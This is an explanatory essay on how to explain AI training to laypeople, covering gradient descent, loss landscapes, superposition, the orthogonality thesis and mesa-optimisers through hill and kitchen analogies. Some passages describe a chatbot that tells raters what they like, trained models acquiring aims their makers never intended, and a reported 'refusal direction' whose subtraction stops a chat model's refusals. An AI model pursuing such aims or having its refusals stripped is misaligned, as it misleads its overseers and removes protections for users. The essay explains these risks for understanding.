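Someone with a detector can still find the slope by taking extra readings. On the example hill, the reading at (4, 1) is 20. If she moves 0.01 east, it is 20.0801. If she goes back and moves 0.01 north, it is 20.0804. Dividing each rise by 0.01 gives slopes of 8.01 and 8.04, both close to the true value of 8.

That took three readings for two parameters, one at the current spot and one more for each parameter. Onepagecode's console with six knobs would need seven. A large language model with a hundred billion parameters would need a hundred billion and one, and each reading means running the model on training examples and computing the loss. The computer would have to repeat all the readings for every step.

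Computers avoid this with backpropagation, a method for computing the gradient. In his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen explains gradient descent first, then admits to "quite a gap" because he hasn't yet said how to compute the gradient.

The takeaway restaurant from earlier is enough to show how it works. Its rule was "minutes = a × kilometres + b", with a at 5 and b at 10, and it predicted 20 minutes for a 2-kilometre trip that took 24. Suppose the loss is the square of the error on this one trip, which is 16. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards:

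1. How does the loss change if the prediction goes up slightly? It falls at a rate of 8 for every extra minute, so this slope is −8.
2. How does the prediction change if b goes up? By 1 minute for every 1 added to b. The slope of the loss for b is therefore −8 × 1 = −8.
3. How does the prediction change if a goes up? By 2 minutes for every 1 added to a, because the trip is 2 kilometres long. The slope for a is −8 × 2 = −16.

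Both slopes are negative, so the update rule raises both parameters, a by twice as much. This makes sense because the prediction was too low.

The computer worked out the −8 once and used it for both parameters. Reusing results this way saves much more work in a neural network. The computer goes back through the network one layer at a time, using what it has worked out for one layer to help find the slopes for all the layers before it. *What is Backpropagation?*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a network with 13,000 weights. Nudging the weights one at a time would mean running the network 13,000 times for each training step, while backpropagation needs one pass forwards and one backwards.

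The backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Computing all the slopes therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three readings, whether the model has two parameters or a hundred billion. On the two-parameter hill this saves nothing. For larger models, *Calculus on Computational Graphs* (2015) estimates that backpropagation can make training ten million times faster than a naive method, so that it takes a week instead of 200,000 years. With a hundred billion parameters, the speedup would be thousands of times greater.

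The woman on the beach can't use this shortcut because she doesn't know the calculation that turns her position into a beep. The computer carried out every step of the calculation from the parameters to the loss, so it can work backwards through those steps. The walker in the fog is a better analogy in this respect, because she can feel the slope under her feet without visiting the neighbouring spots.

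### Where the mountain story comes from

Explanations that use the mountain analogy have not always distinguished slopes from readings. Sam Kellogg's *The Mountain in the Machine* (2021) traces the history of what Kellogg calls "gradient narratives". The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published gradient descent in 1847 as a way to approximate the orbits of stars, and few people used it for about a century. In 1944 the logician Haskell Curry, who was working on fire control for the US Army, described it in terms of steps and the "natural valleys" of a surface.

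In 1951 the statistician George Box and his colleague K. B. Wilson used the method at Imperial Chemical Industries to look for the temperature, pressure and other settings that would give the highest yield. They drew the results like a contour map. Box also built a three-dimensional model of such a surface, an early use of the hill to explain the method to laypeople, because he thought managers without mathematical training needed to follow the results.

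The earliest complete version Kellogg found is in a 1962 paper on flight paths by Arthur Bryson and Walter Denham. Bryson had climbed many peaks in the Rocky Mountains. He and Denham compare the method to climbing a mountain in dense fog: the climbers go a certain distance in the steepest direction, then work out the direction again and continue. They might climb a lesser peak and never notice. Kellogg finds a mountain, a lone climber, fog and a fixed goal in later versions too. In their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig compare "hill climbing" to looking for the top of Mount Everest in thick fog while suffering from amnesia. The amnesia represents the program's storing only its current position.

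The way the climber finds the route changed between these versions. Bryson and Denham's climbers use the slope to work out the steepest direction. The program in Russell and Norvig's passage compares readings from neighbouring spots and stops when none has a higher value. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), a book for the general public, Pedro Domingos describes a kidnap victim, blindfolded in the Himalayas, who feels around with one foot for the highest point within reach and steps there. Domingos calls this gradient ascent, but a climber who tests several points and picks the best is also comparing readings. Kellogg treats all of these as one story, which is reasonable in a history of an image, but a listener who hears Domingos's version learns a method that would need far too much computation for a large model.

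Kellogg mainly asks why the mountain lasted when other pictures, such as a mosquito in a 2019 explanation by Chris Anderson, did not catch on. Kellogg's answer is that AI researchers and mountaineers share an ideal of the lone hero who pushes past every limit. This is an interpretation of texts, and Kellogg doesn't test what listeners take from them. Still, it is a good reason to add "The model wants to get to the bottom" to the list of false conclusions, since a computer training a model is subtracting one list of numbers from another and doesn't have a mountaineer's ambitions.

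### Is training "trial and error"?

People often describe training as trial and error. Taken literally, this means trying a change, keeping it if the result improves, and undoing it if not. On the hill, the walker would step in a random direction, check her height, and go back if she had climbed.

Trying random steps and keeping the ones that lead downhill would work on a hill with two parameters. At almost any spot, about half of all tiny random steps lead downhill. But in a model with a hundred billion parameters, a typical random direction is only about 1/300,000 as steep as the steepest one, so nearly all the effort would be wasted. Kellogg also contrasts the gradient method with "mere trial and error", which becomes untenable with thousands or millions of variables.

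In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A page on the book's companion site, *Why does gradient descent matter?*, describes the result of training as something that a simple optimizer found by "tweaking a hundred billion numbers by trial and error". This is wrong about how the numbers change, because the computer doesn't test a tweak before making it or undo the ones that fail.

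The phrase is a summary on a supporting page, though. According to *Resources for Chapter 2* on the same site, the book itself explains what gradient descent is. Another page there, *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, correctly refers to "using calculus to tweak the parameters". The argument also doesn't depend on trial and error, because its point is that no engineer deliberately chose the solution, which is equally true when a computer calculates every tweak.

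The loose wording can still make a listener distrust the rest of the argument. If she takes it literally, she may rightly doubt that anyone could find a hundred billion good numbers by guessing.

Ajeya Cotra is more careful in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*. She first describes local search, in which a computer picks a model at random, tries small tweaks until one performs better, and repeats this. She then calls the usual training method "a form of local search", but explains that it calculates the most helpful tweak from a slope for each parameter, because trying random tweaks becomes impractical with billions of parameters. Without that explanation, a reader would wrongly conclude from her definition that the method finds improvements by trying tweaks out.

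She compares this to being able to "try every possible direction at once". This describes a gradient well, except that the walker doesn't have to try any direction to know its slope. On the example hill, the two slopes of 8 are enough to work out the slope in every other direction. Going north-east, the slope is about 11.3. Going south-east, the ground is level at first, because the rise to the east cancels the fall to the south.

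Other parts of AI development do involve trial and error. Engineers must choose the learning rate and the number of neurons in a network before training starts, often by testing several values. Ramakrishnan (2024), in a lecture at MIT, tried several numbers of neurons before settling on 16. A system that learns a game also tries moves and wins or loses, and Cotra notes that these games supply its training data. But when a neural network learns this way, the computer normally still uses the results to calculate how to change each parameter.

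By the hill analogy, some speakers may mean only that the computer measures an error, makes a correction and measures again. That is true of training, but listeners can't tell which meaning the speaker intends. A speaker could instead say: "A computer works out which way to nudge each of the model's hundred billion numbers to make the answers a little less wrong. It nudges them all at once and repeats this many times, and nobody picks the final numbers."

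## What the hill picture gets wrong about training

A layperson who understands the hill picture will draw some false conclusions from it. Most of them do her little harm. The exception is the belief that the AI is the walker, which distorts much of her later thinking about the risks of AI.

### "Training gets stuck in the nearest hollow"

A listener who pictures the walker stuck in a hollow, where every direction leads up, may conclude that a model's quality depends on where the walk happened to start, or that bigger models must get stuck more often.

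Level ground is not always the bottom of a hollow. The top of a mountain pass is level, but the ground rises towards the peaks on both sides and falls towards the valleys in front and behind. Mathematicians call this a saddle point. The surface with height 5x² − y² has one at (0, 0), where going east or west leads up and going north or south leads down.

Suppose the walker starts at (1, 0.01) on this ground with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.1. After 10 steps she is at about (0.001, 0.026), the height has dropped from 5 to just under 0, and the ground is so close to level that she could mistake it for the bottom. But y keeps growing. After 50 steps it is 1.17, her height is −1.4, and she is descending quickly.

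We can roughly estimate how often a level spot is a real hollow by flipping a coin for each direction, with heads meaning the ground curves up and tails meaning it curves down. The spot is a hollow only if every coin lands heads. The probability is 1/4 with 2 directions and about one in a million with 20. With a hundred billion directions, the probability written as a decimal has some 30 billion zeros before the first nonzero digit.

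Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, gave a more careful version of this argument. They drew on results from statistical physics about randomly generated functions, in which saddle points outnumber hollows by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The hollows in these functions also lie almost as low as the lowest point. This second result is more reassuring, because a walker stuck in such a hollow has lost very little. They then found roughly the same pattern in a small network trained on shrunken images.

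Plus wrote in 2021 that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proved this mathematically. Bengio is a co-author of the 2014 paper, but the paper contains only a theory of random functions and a test on a small network. The loss of a real network isn't a random function, so the argument relies on resemblance, much like the ones explainers make.

Unlike coin flips, the curvatures in different directions are not independent, because all the parameters work together to produce the same outputs. Gradient descent also drifts away from saddle points and settles only where no direction leads down, rather than picking level spots at random, so the walker can end up in a hollow even if hollows are rare.

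One can easily construct a landscape where this happens. Each parameter gets its own copy of a curve with two hollows, one deeper than the other, and a hump between them. The height of the landscape is the sum of all the curves. Each curve has three level spots, the two hollows and the top of the hump, so with 20 parameters the landscape has 3²⁰ level spots, about 3.5 billion. Of these, 2²⁰, about a million, are hollows. Only about one level spot in 3,300 is a hollow, yet the downhill walker ends in a hollow practically every time. If each parameter is equally likely to end in either of its two hollows, her chance of finding the deepest hollow in the landscape is about one in a million. *Ab initio Random Structure Searching* (2011) applies similar reasoning to atoms: if the parts of a large system settle independently, the number of stable arrangements grows exponentially with its size.

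So a large number of dimensions doesn't rule out bad hollows, and whether they are a problem depends on the networks people actually train. In practice, these networks usually train well. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, note that training usually reaches about the same performance from many random starting points, but they doubt the usual explanation. Dauphin and colleagues had located level spots with Newton's method, which looks for level ground by following changes in steepness. Frye and colleagues show that such methods can stall on an even ramp, where the ground slopes but the slope doesn't change. Their own searches produced a pattern strikingly like the one Dauphin and colleagues found, even though many of the places where the searches ended were probably not level. They also cite theoretical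 work that finds bad hollows in almost all neural networks.

Some networks do have serious trouble with training. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) found that very deep image classifiers became hard or impossible to train without skip connections, which carry information past some layers. Plots of their loss landscapes changed from nearly bowl-shaped to chaotic. Engineers avoid much of the problem by choosing a network with a better landscape.

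The most direct evidence for language models comes from *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 3,000 snapshots from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. It found directions in which the ground still curved downward, so the walker was not in a closed hollow. After the opening phase of training, these downward curves were less than a tenth as strong as the strongest upward curve. The researchers write in the abstract that they always observed this, but in the results they write, more cautiously, that they observed it at many snapshots.

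In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the ground resembles a simple bowl. At intervals while training a 150-million-parameter model, they fitted a bowl to the ground around the model's current position, continued training on the bowl instead of the real loss, and compared the results. In one series of runs, a bowl fitted halfway through training became inaccurate almost immediately, but one fitted at the 90 percent mark predicted the fall in the real loss to within a tenth for another 8.4 percent of the run. The researchers left downward curves out of the bowls, so those curves apparently matter little over such a stretch late in training.

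There is less evidence about larger models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that most studies of curvature use networks of around 10 million parameters. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) plots the loss of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, along 100 random lines and reports both sharp upward and sharp downward curves. But it measures curvature from the loss at points about 0.0001 apart. The usual formula divides by the square of that distance, which multiplies any rounding error by 100 million, so the reported curvature may be mostly noise.

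Believing that training gets stuck in hollows does a layperson little harm unless she bases predictions on it, such as that AI progress will end because bigger models get trapped. An explainer can reply that training runs from different starting points usually end up about equally low.

### "The landscape is a surface one can look at"

Nobody could survey an entire loss landscape, though pictures of them look like photographs of mountains and may lead viewers to think somebody has. Testing every combination of just two settings for each of 300 parameters would take more measurements than there are atoms in the observable universe.

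A plot shows a thin cut through the landscape. Its maker starts from a trained model's parameters and picks two directions, each of which is a list of changes to all the parameters. Every point on the plot is the original model plus some amount of the first direction and some amount of the second:

height at (α, β) = loss(original parameters + α × first direction + β × second direction)

A computer calculates the loss at each point on a grid of α and β values, so a 50-by-50 grid takes 2,500 calculations. The result is accurate at those points but doesn't show the loss anywhere else.

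The shape of the cut depends on choices the viewer doesn't see. In many networks, multiplying the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves every output the same. But a change of one unit is then smaller relative to the first layer's weights and larger relative to the second's, so a plot of the same network can look flatter or sharper. Li and colleagues compared a model trained on small batches of examples with one trained on large batches, and the small-batch model seemed to sit in the wider valley. When they switched on a standard setting that shrinks the weights during training, the large-batch model seemed to have the wider valley, although the small-batch model still did better on new images. They therefore scale their random directions to the size of the network's weights.

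That doesn't help with saddle points, which random cuts can hide. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, constructed a saddle point with 1,000 directions that curve up and a smaller number that curve down. A random direction is a mixture of all of these, so its curvature is close to their average, which is upward. Of 10,000 random cuts, only about 0.5 percent showed a saddle, and the typical cut looked like a hollow. In the random cut for a real image classifier with 855,770 parameters, training also seemed to have ended at the bottom of a bowl, but a cut along the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature showed a way down.

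Animated versions add another illusion, in which a deep valley seems to open out of nowhere. Taranto and Addie, in *Survey of Loss Landscape Surfaces*, pass on a popular video's point that a two-dimensional slice can change abruptly as training moves through the dimensions the picture leaves out.

A cut can also show separate hollows that are connected. Suppose a model predicts how long a trip takes by multiplying its distance by one parameter, p, and then by another, q. If a 1-kilometre trip took 6 minutes, the model is exactly right whenever p × q = 6. Two such settings are (2, 3) and (6, 1). The point halfway between them, (4, 2), predicts 8 minutes, so a plot along the straight line from one to the other shows two hollows with a ridge between them. But the walker can get across without climbing by following the curve p × q = 6, which passes through (3, 2) and (4, 1.5).

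Large networks have many level paths like this one, because their neighbouring layers allow the same trade. The example shows why "the bottom" is a misleading phrase, since the low ground may be a long, winding valley floor with no single lowest point. It doesn't show that two separately trained models are connected, because every model on such a path gives identical answers.

None of this matters much to a layperson unless she sees a plot. She may then ask why the engineers don't just look for the dangerous valleys and avoid them. A caption can prevent this question by calling the plot a two-dimensional section, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) does.

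### "The ground stays still"

A walker who returns to the same spot on a real hill feels the same slope. In training, the slope measured at the same spot usually differs each time, because the computer uses a small random sample of the training examples, called a mini-batch, and draws a new sample for each step. Using all the examples every time would take far too long, according to a second Plus article, from 2024.

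The takeaway restaurant's two trips show the effect. With a at 5, b at 10 and the squared error as the loss, the 2-kilometre trip gave slopes of −16 for a and −8 for b. The rule already predicted the 4-kilometre trip exactly, so that trip alone gives slopes of zero, as if the ground were level. The slope of the hill in the usual story is the average of the slopes from the two trips.

Suppose the computer happens to draw the short trip and takes a step with a learning rate of 0.01. This changes a to 5.16 and b to 10.08. The prediction for the short trip improves from 20 minutes to 20.4, but the prediction for the long trip rises from the correct 30 to 30.72. If the computer draws the long trip next, the slopes point the other way and the walker goes partly back.

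The path wanders, and a single step can lead uphill on the full landscape. *Plus* adds that a stray step may lift the walker out of a small dip. Larger batches make the measured slope steadier but require more computation per step.

The walker may go up and down even when the measurement is exact. On the example hill in the previous section, any learning rate above 0.25 sent her farther away with each step. That limit is 2 divided by the strongest curvature, which was 8. Cai and colleagues describe an earlier finding that when a network is trained on all its examples at once, the walker tends to move onto more sharply curved ground until the limit falls to about the learning rate she is using. After that, her height rises and falls from step to step but drops in the long run.

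Their own experiments suggest that language models often train close to such a limit too, except with small batches or after a large cut in the learning rate. Meterez and colleagues, who varied the batch size as well as the learning rate, disagree about small batches. They conclude that small-batch training is also near a limit, but one set by the noise in the samples.

The full landscape stays fixed only while the training examples stay the same. When a system learns from games it plays, the games change as its play improves, and the landscape changes with them.

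Few lay listeners need to hear this. It helps when someone expects two training runs to produce the same model because they assume training is as repeatable as a spreadsheet calculation.

### "The AI is the walker and wants to reach the bottom"

A model's parameters define it, so on the hill the model is the spot where the walker is standing. A separate program, called the optimiser, takes the gradient and changes the parameters. Even careful explainers say the model does this. After describing the walk, Plus writes that "machine learning models do the mathematical analogue of this feeling around".

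When training ends, the developers keep the last position the optimiser reached. The chatbot that people talk to is a copy of that position. It doesn't move while it answers, and nothing measures the slope.

Listeners who take the AI for the walker give the model the walker's motive, which can mislead them in opposite ways. Some are reassured because the makers chose what counts as "down", so they think the AI must want what its makers want. Others picture something that will push past any obstacle to get lower, and are alarmed.

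What a low loss does establish is that the outputs matched the training examples well. The restaurant's improved rule, with a at 3 and b at 18, fits both recorded trips exactly. Now add a third parameter, c:

minutes = 3 × kilometres + 18 + c × (kilometres − 2) × (kilometres − 4)

For the two recorded trips, one of the brackets is zero, so c has no effect on the loss. The walker can change c by any amount without moving uphill or downhill.

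| Value of c | 2 km (recorded) | 4 km (recorded) | 3 km (new) | 10 km (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 1 | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 26 minutes | 96 minutes |
| −1 | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 28 minutes | 0 minutes |

All three models have a loss of zero, so the height of the ground cannot show which model training has produced. Their predictions are nearly the same for a 3-kilometre trip, which resembles the recorded trips, but very different for a 10-kilometre trip.

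Real networks have messier versions of the same problem. Frye and colleagues point out that training from a different starting point can produce a different model with the same performance. Li and colleagues mention that simple gradient methods often bring the training loss close to zero even after researchers randomly shuffle the labels, which leaves nothing to learn that would help with a new image. In another image classifier, Böttcher and Wheeler followed the direction of strongest downward curvature and found a point where the training loss was less than a tenth of its value at the end of training, but the loss on images outside the training set was large.

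The loss is even weaker evidence of what a model aims at, if it aims at anything. Two chatbots could give the same answers to every training question even if one produces whatever answer is best supported and the other produces whatever answer its raters would like. As long as the raters can check the facts, both chatbots get the same score. They may differ on a question that nobody can check, and we couldn't predict that from the fact that both are at the bottom of the hill.

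It would be just as wrong to tell a listener that a model cannot have goals because it is only a spot on a hill. The optimiser moves towards parameters whose outputs score well, and some of those parameters might make a system act as if it were pursuing a goal, including one its makers never intended. To find out whether they do, people have to test the model in new situations or study what its parameters do. Arguments that AI will be dangerous often depend on this gap between a good score and what the model will do elsewhere, so a listener who thinks the AI is the walker can't properly assess them.

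Small changes of wording help. "The AI learns to get lower" suggests that the AI adjusts itself, while "a computer adjusts the AI so that it makes fewer errors on the examples" makes it clear that a separate program does the adjusting.

### The hill in one minute

A short explanation has room for two warnings at most. The hollows, the plots and the shifting ground can wait until someone asks about them. The two worth including are that the AI isn't the walker and that low ground is only a good score on the training examples. To check whether they got through, the explainer can ask whether two AIs with the same training score will behave the same way. A spoken version might go like this:

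"Training an AI is a bit like walking down a hill in thick fog. You can't see the bottom, but you can feel which way the ground slopes, so you keep taking small steps down. The spot where you're standing is the AI's settings, which are billions of numbers, and your height is how badly the AI does on its practice examples. A separate program keeps nudging the numbers to bring the height down. The comparison goes wrong in two places. First, the walker is that program, not the AI. The AI is the spot where the program stops, and it isn't trying to get to the bottom. Second, a low spot isn't necessarily a good one, because it only means the AI did well on the practice examples. Somebody still has to find out what it does with everything else."

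## Explaining orthogonality with a kitchen

"Orthogonality" is hard to explain partly because people who work on AI use the word for two different things. In the mathematics of machine learning, two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles. In arguments about AI risk, the orthogonality thesis is the philosophical claim that how intelligent a system is does not determine what it is trying to achieve. The thesis uses the geometric term only as a metaphor.

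A kitchen can illustrate either meaning. Salt and sugar change a soup in separate ways, and a cook's skill doesn't determine which dish she makes. But a listener who hears both meanings explained with the same kitchen may merge them. She might conclude that researchers looked inside a model and found its intelligence at right angles to its goals, or that the thesis is a theorem. It is safer to finish one scene before starting the other and to say that the two meanings are unrelated.

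The salt-and-sugar and cook-and-dish scenes here are made up, not taken from published work. *How AI actually learns* also uses a kitchen analogy, but for a model's weights, which it compares to the amounts of sugar and ginger in a cup of chai.

### Salt, sugar and right angles

Suppose taste has only two axes, saltiness and sweetness, and we describe each ingredient by what one spoonful adds to each. Salt is (1, 0) and sugar is (0, 1). To get the dot product of two directions, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results. For salt and sugar, this is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal, and a cook can correct the saltiness without changing the sweetness.

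A sauce that adds 3 units of saltiness and 2 of sweetness can be written as (3, 2). Its dot product with salt is 3, but a stronger sauce with the same balance of tastes would have a larger dot product. Dividing by the lengths of both directions gives the cosine, which depends only on the angle between them. Salt has length 1 and the sauce has length √(3² + 2²), or about 3.61, so the cosine is 3 / 3.61, or about 0.83.

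| Compared with adding salt | Direction | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a very salty stock | (5, 0) | 1 | 0° |
| Adding the sauce | (3, 2) | 0.83 | 34° |
| Adding sugar | (0, 1) | 0 | 90° |
| Taking salt out | (−1, 0) | −1 | 180° |

The last row is there because people often take "orthogonal" to mean "opposite". Sugar is not the opposite of salt.

"Independent" is also imprecise, because in mathematics two things can be linearly independent without being orthogonal. Suppose the soup needs 2 more units of sweetness and no more salt, but the cook has only salt and the sauce. One spoonful of sauce adds the sweetness along with 3 units of unwanted saltiness, so she would have to take 3 spoonfuls of salt back out. Salt and the sauce are linearly independent because some combination of the two reaches any taste, if amounts can be negative. But they aren't orthogonal, so using one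 means compensating with the other. The analogy fails here because a cook can't take salt out of a soup, while a computer can subtract a direction as easily as it adds one.

An experienced cook may rightly object that a pinch of salt can make food taste sweeter. The speaker can avoid this problem by letting the axes represent grams of salt and sugar in the pot instead of how salty and sweet the food tastes.

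### Room for more directions than axes

The two-taste kitchen leaves out the property that matters most in large models. A flat graph has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, three dimensions have room for three, and 10,000 dimensions have room for 10,000. But if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, 10,000 dimensions have room for an enormous number of directions.

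The cosine between two random directions in 10,000 dimensions is typically about 0.01 in size. To see why, we can rotate the space so that the first direction lies along one axis. If the second direction has length 1, the cosine is its coordinate on that axis. The squares of its 10,000 coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/10,000 on average, and the square root of that is 0.01. In general, the typical size of the cosine is 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions.

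| Dimensions | Typical cosine of two random directions | Angle with that cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.58 | 55° |
| 384 | 0.051 | 87.1° |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 89.0° |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 89.4° |

This is also why random steps were hopeless on the hill with a hundred billion parameters. A random direction there is almost at right angles to the steepest one.

Random vectors in high dimensions are rarely far from perpendicular. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) drew 100,000 random pairs in 3,072 dimensions, and the smallest angle was 85.29 degrees. In 768 dimensions, the typical cosine is still small, at about 0.036. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) gives the typical size of the fluctuations as about 0.0013, which is 28 times too small. That number is the variance, the average of the *squared* cosine, and the typical cosine is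 its square root.

Because random directions rarely come close to each other, a space can hold many that are all far apart. A standard probability argument shows that 10,000 dimensions have room for more than 70 billion directions, with every pair within six degrees of a right angle. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) uses this kind of result to explain how a network with only thousands of dimensions per layer could represent the millions of concepts it seems to have learned.

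While a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often think of a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of those lists. If the feature is present, the list contains some amount of that direction. Storing more features than the space has dimensions is called superposition. This causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

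Levine illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, spread out like the points of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. When two neighbouring features are present at strength 1, a reading along either direction gives 1.31.

In 10,000 dimensions each overlap is much smaller, but overlaps add up. If the directions are random, 100 other features at strength 1 typically change a feature's reading by about 0.1. With 10,000 other features, the disturbance is about as large as the feature itself. Superposition therefore depends on few features being present at once. This is plausible for text, since features about penguins, for example, are rarely relevant to a page about tax law.

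The angles alone don't guarantee that a mixture can be separated. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a rule that treats negative readings as zero recovers it exactly. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the readings are the same as if none were present. The kitchen analogy can't show this because no three ingredients cancel one another out and leave plain water.

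Overlap between directions matters to anyone who hopes to inspect or adjust a model one feature at a time. Levine reports that Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in several publicly released chat models. Adding it makes a model refuse requests, and subtracting it stops the refusals. Either change also alters the reading of any feature whose direction overlaps with that one, much as the sauce's sweetness changes when the cook only wanted to add salt.

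We don't yet know how far superposition explains real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks, but called it "very unclear" what to generalise from them. Shi and colleagues mention concepts in trained language models that span several dimensions or lie along curves, which don't fit the idea of one direction per feature. Training also doesn't pick directions at random. In some small models, features that tend to occur together end up in clusters. So *Epistemology of Generative AI* is wrong to conclude that almost all pairs of representations are unrelated in meaning "by default".

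A lay listener doesn't need the kitchen analogy or most of this detail. It is enough to say that a model can keep millions of concepts in a few thousand numbers because the concepts overlap slightly, and that the overlap makes them hard to separate.

### The cook and the dish

The other kitchen has a cook, who may be a beginner or a master. She may want to make a birthday cake or a soup so salty that nobody can eat it. Even if we know she is a master, we cannot tell which she wants to make. If she wants to make the soup, her skill makes her better at it.

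This analogy illustrates the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. In the kitchen, the final goal is the dish, and buying ingredients and sharpening knives are only steps towards it. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on an island and making as many paperclips as possible.

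| In the kitchen (source) | In the thesis (target) |
|---|---|
| How skilled the cook is | How intelligent the system is |
| The dish she wants to make | Its final goal |
| Shopping and sharpening knives | Steps that help with the goal |
| The customer's order | Nothing |

Explainers need to say the last row aloud. The thesis is about what the system itself pursues, which may differ from what anyone asked for. Most people picture a cook in a restaurant, where a customer chooses the dish, so they may hear "a very intelligent AI will make whatever we order". A cook alone at home, making what she likes, is a better analogy.

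Listeners may also object that no good cook would *want* to ruin a soup, because good cooks care about food. A similar objection to the thesis is that a truly intelligent machine would realise that making paperclips is pointless. Bostrom answers by defining "intelligence" narrowly. Even if some moral facts would move anyone who fully understood them, a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever is needed to understand them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who plans carefully for his future but never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but his odd preference doesn't make him bad at planning. A speaker using the kitchen analogy therefore has to explain that a "skilled" cook is only one who is good at making the dish she has in mind.

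Bostrom also allows for exceptions, which the kitchen analogy illustrates well. A beginner can't try to make a soufflé if she can't understand what one is, and a very simple system may likewise lack the memory for a complicated goal. A cook who wants to forget how to cook, and can, won't stay skilled for long. Similarly, a system that wants to be stupid and can modify itself probably won't stay intelligent.

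### Possible, likely and trained

The words "in principle" tend to disappear when someone retells the thesis as a story about a cook. Suppose a town has 200 cooks.

| | Want to feed people well | Want to make inedible soup |
|---|---|---|
| 100 excellent cooks | 95 | 5 |
| 100 poor cooks | 60 | 40 |

In this town, skill and aims are related, since an excellent cook is much more likely to be harmless. The thesis is still true of these cooks because every combination of skill and aim exists. It would also be true if the 95 and the 5 changed places, or if no excellent cook wanted inedible soup but such a cook could exist. The thesis only covers which combinations are possible, so we can't use it to work out how common each one is.

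People do confuse the two. In a forum discussion about the word "orthogonal", one commenter summarised the thesis as a correlation of essentially zero between goals and intelligence. A commenter on the post *Orthogonality is expensive* correctly distinguished the claim that intelligence and goals need not go together from the claim that they never do. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people who argue for taking AI risk seriously slide from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible, which is easy to defend, to the claim that it is likely, which needs its own evidence. This is a fair warning to speakers. The thesis counters the argument that a superintelligent machine would *have* to be kind because it is so intelligent, but it provides no estimate of the danger.

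Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it is easy to give a superintelligent system the goal we choose. This might be hard even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. The kitchen analogy can also obscure this difficulty, because a listener may assume that the cook learned to cook first and chose a dish afterwards. That would suggest that AI companies build the intelligence and then install a goal, so that fixing a bad goal is as easy as handing over a different recipe.

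In current practice, training shapes a model's skills and goals together. According to Levine, developers have added some stages to shape a model's personality and values, and others to improve its mathematics and coding. But these stages adjust the same model, so work on skill can change what it tends to pursue. Training is more like a cookery school than a cook with a recipe book. A student who spends years there winning prizes for elaborate cakes becomes good at making them, and may also come to care about prizes.

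*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes being able to build a system for any goal from being able to build one that can switch between goals while it runs. A cook who makes soup or cake as orders come in illustrates the second ability, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply.

### The risotto and the mesa-optimiser

Another kitchen analogy is about what training might produce. Isabel Dahlgren's *AI safety lingo*, a list of analogies for 20 technical terms, explains "base optimiser" and "mesa-optimiser" with a risotto. The base optimiser is a chef who wants to cook a good risotto. She learns that seasoning makes a huge difference, and the mesa-optimiser is a process for perfecting the seasoning.

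The terms come from research on how trained models might acquire aims of their own. The base optimiser is the training process, such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model to improve a score. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some aim. The term exists because that aim may not match the score.

The risotto analogy correctly shows one search for something good giving rise to another. But seasoning is part of making risotto, so perfecting it serves the chef's goal, and a listener will infer that a mesa-optimiser also serves its makers' goal. The chef also does the seasoning herself and can stop whenever she likes, whereas a mesa-optimiser would be the finished product, still running after training has ended. Dahlgren assumes that her readers already know the terms and leaves out exact definitions, so they may correct for both problems, but a layperson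 can't.

Two people in the kitchen work better than one.

| Technical idea | Dahlgren's risotto | Owner and apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| The training process | The chef | The owner's corrections after each plate |
| The score it improves | How good the risotto is | The owner's mark for the plate |
| A trained model with an aim | A process for perfecting the seasoning | The apprentice |
| That model's aim | Good seasoning | Whatever the apprentice has come to want |

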